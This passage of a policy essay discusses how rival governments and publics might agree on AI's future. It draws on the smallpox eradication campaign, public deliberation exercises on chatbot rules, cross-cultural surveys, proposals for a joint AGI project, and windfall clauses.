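The smallpox campaign fits Sunstein's account well, because audiences with different reasons could support the same vaccinations. Johnson presented American support to the world as a way to rise above the Cold War. Manela found that an official in his administration justified such programmes at home as a way to win it, arguing that disease and poverty bred communism.

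In 2021 the AI researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrowed the idea, proposing an incompletely theorized agreement between people worried about present harms from AI and people worried about future ones. Between governments, the most promising subjects for agreement are probably practical, such as keeping a model inside its test environment. A government that wants AI to remain a tool needs that containment to work, and so does one that hopes to build superintelligence in 2040.

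The weakness of such agreements is that the parties may later need the reasons they left out. Suppose one government accepts a halt because it never wants superintelligence, and another because it wants ten more years of safety research. When the second wants to resume development after ten years, they will accuse each other of bad faith. The smallpox campaign avoided this problem because it had an obvious end, at zero cases. A halt on AI would need an agreed review date, so that a disagreement over the final aim did not look like cheating.

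### What do ordinary people want?

Most of these pictures come from a small number of American researchers, investors and writers. There have been some attempts to ask other people.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to write rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The participants, who were broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The voting revealed two groups with different outlooks, but they agreed on most statements. About half the ideas in the public's rules also appeared in Anthropic's own rules.

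That October, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta ran a forum for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants answered the same survey before and after reading briefing material, discussing it online in small groups and questioning experts. They became slightly more positive about AI, and broadly accepted chatbots that behave like humans as long as users know they are talking to a machine.

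Both exercises suggest that strangers can agree on how a chatbot should behave, which is encouraging for Sunstein's kind of agreement. But companies that sell chatbots helped to organise the exercises and chose the subject. The participants were not deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence, and neither exercise included people in China.

Research that does include Chinese participants has found differences. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Xiao Ge and colleagues reported that Chinese participants thought it less important to control AI than European Americans did, and more important to feel connected to it. An earlier online experiment, the Moral Machine, collected almost 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, from people in 233 countries and territories. The preference for saving the young over the old was weaker in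 a group of mostly Asian countries. The players were volunteers, so they don't represent their countries, and their choices about car crashes are weak evidence of what people think about superintelligence. Still, these findings are a reason to check the assumption that the whole world sees AI as a tool to be kept under control.

### Sharing the benefits, or building AGI together

A forum post, *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, proposes that rivals merge their efforts into one AI programme under international oversight. It argues that the economic gains would be similar whether countries worked together or alone, but that working alone carries far greater risks of war and loss of control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think cooperation would bring most of the benefits people expect from winning a race.

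A shared picture of the future could probably unite rivals around medicine, since a cancer drug works equally well whoever discovers it. But military power is worth much less when a rival has it too. The US government's 2025 AI plan called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", and a government that mainly wants to be ahead cannot achieve that through a joint project.

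A joint project would also teach engineers from every member country how to build AGI, and any member could take that knowledge home and race. Atoms for Peace had the same problem, and AI would be harder to control than reactors because a stolen model can be copied so easily. Governments would still need inspectors to check that nobody was running a secret programme. If the inspectors were good enough to do that, governments could get much of the safety by limiting their separate programmes, although a joint project would at least let each side see how far the other had got.

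Sharing the products of AI is safer than sharing the means of making it. Just as the Soviet Union gave away finished vaccine, a country could give others new medicines or access to a model kept in a guarded data centre. Recipients may find this unsatisfactory because a country that depends on a foreign data centre can lose access in a political dispute. They may also want to master the technology themselves, as countries without nuclear technology did in the 1950s.

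Money is easier to share, at least in theory. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits, such as those above 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Such a promise costs a company almost nothing while those profits are unlikely. If the profits did arrive, the company might by then be too powerful for anyone to make it pay. Paying smaller sums from the start would be more convincing.

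This idea has come up before in discussions about China. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, summarises a 2019 meeting in San Francisco where the researcher Brian Tse named widely shared benefits as one of four subjects for cooperation with Chinese AI developers. The report noted that Baidu had become the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group. Baidu left the following year.

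### Whose future is it?

Alexander hopes Americans will remember the arrival of AI alongside the Revolution and D-Day as one of their country's finest hours. That may be a good way to win over Washington, but it is unlikely to inspire anyone in Beijing. He expects the rest of the world to join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Most of humanity would therefore receive an income but have very little say in decisions. Alexander calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" because he thinks no other country can do much with AI.

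A project for all of humanity can still be imposed on the people it is meant to help. Even the eradication of smallpox, which hardly anyone regrets, raises this problem. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, object to histories in which a few Americans taught everyone else how to beat the disease. They show that Soviet diplomacy and national vaccination campaigns had made progress before the American-backed expansion of 1967. They also mention research on vaccinators' use of force in South Asia, where some people strongly resisted. There is far less agreement about superintelligence than there was about smallpox.

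Governments can lift a halt to AI development if they come to think it was a mistake, but people who hand power to a superintelligence may never get it back. That is a good argument for requiring much broader agreement before a handover than before a halt. A halt is still not neutral, because some people would die waiting for treatments that faster AI might have found, and most of them would have had no vote on the halt.
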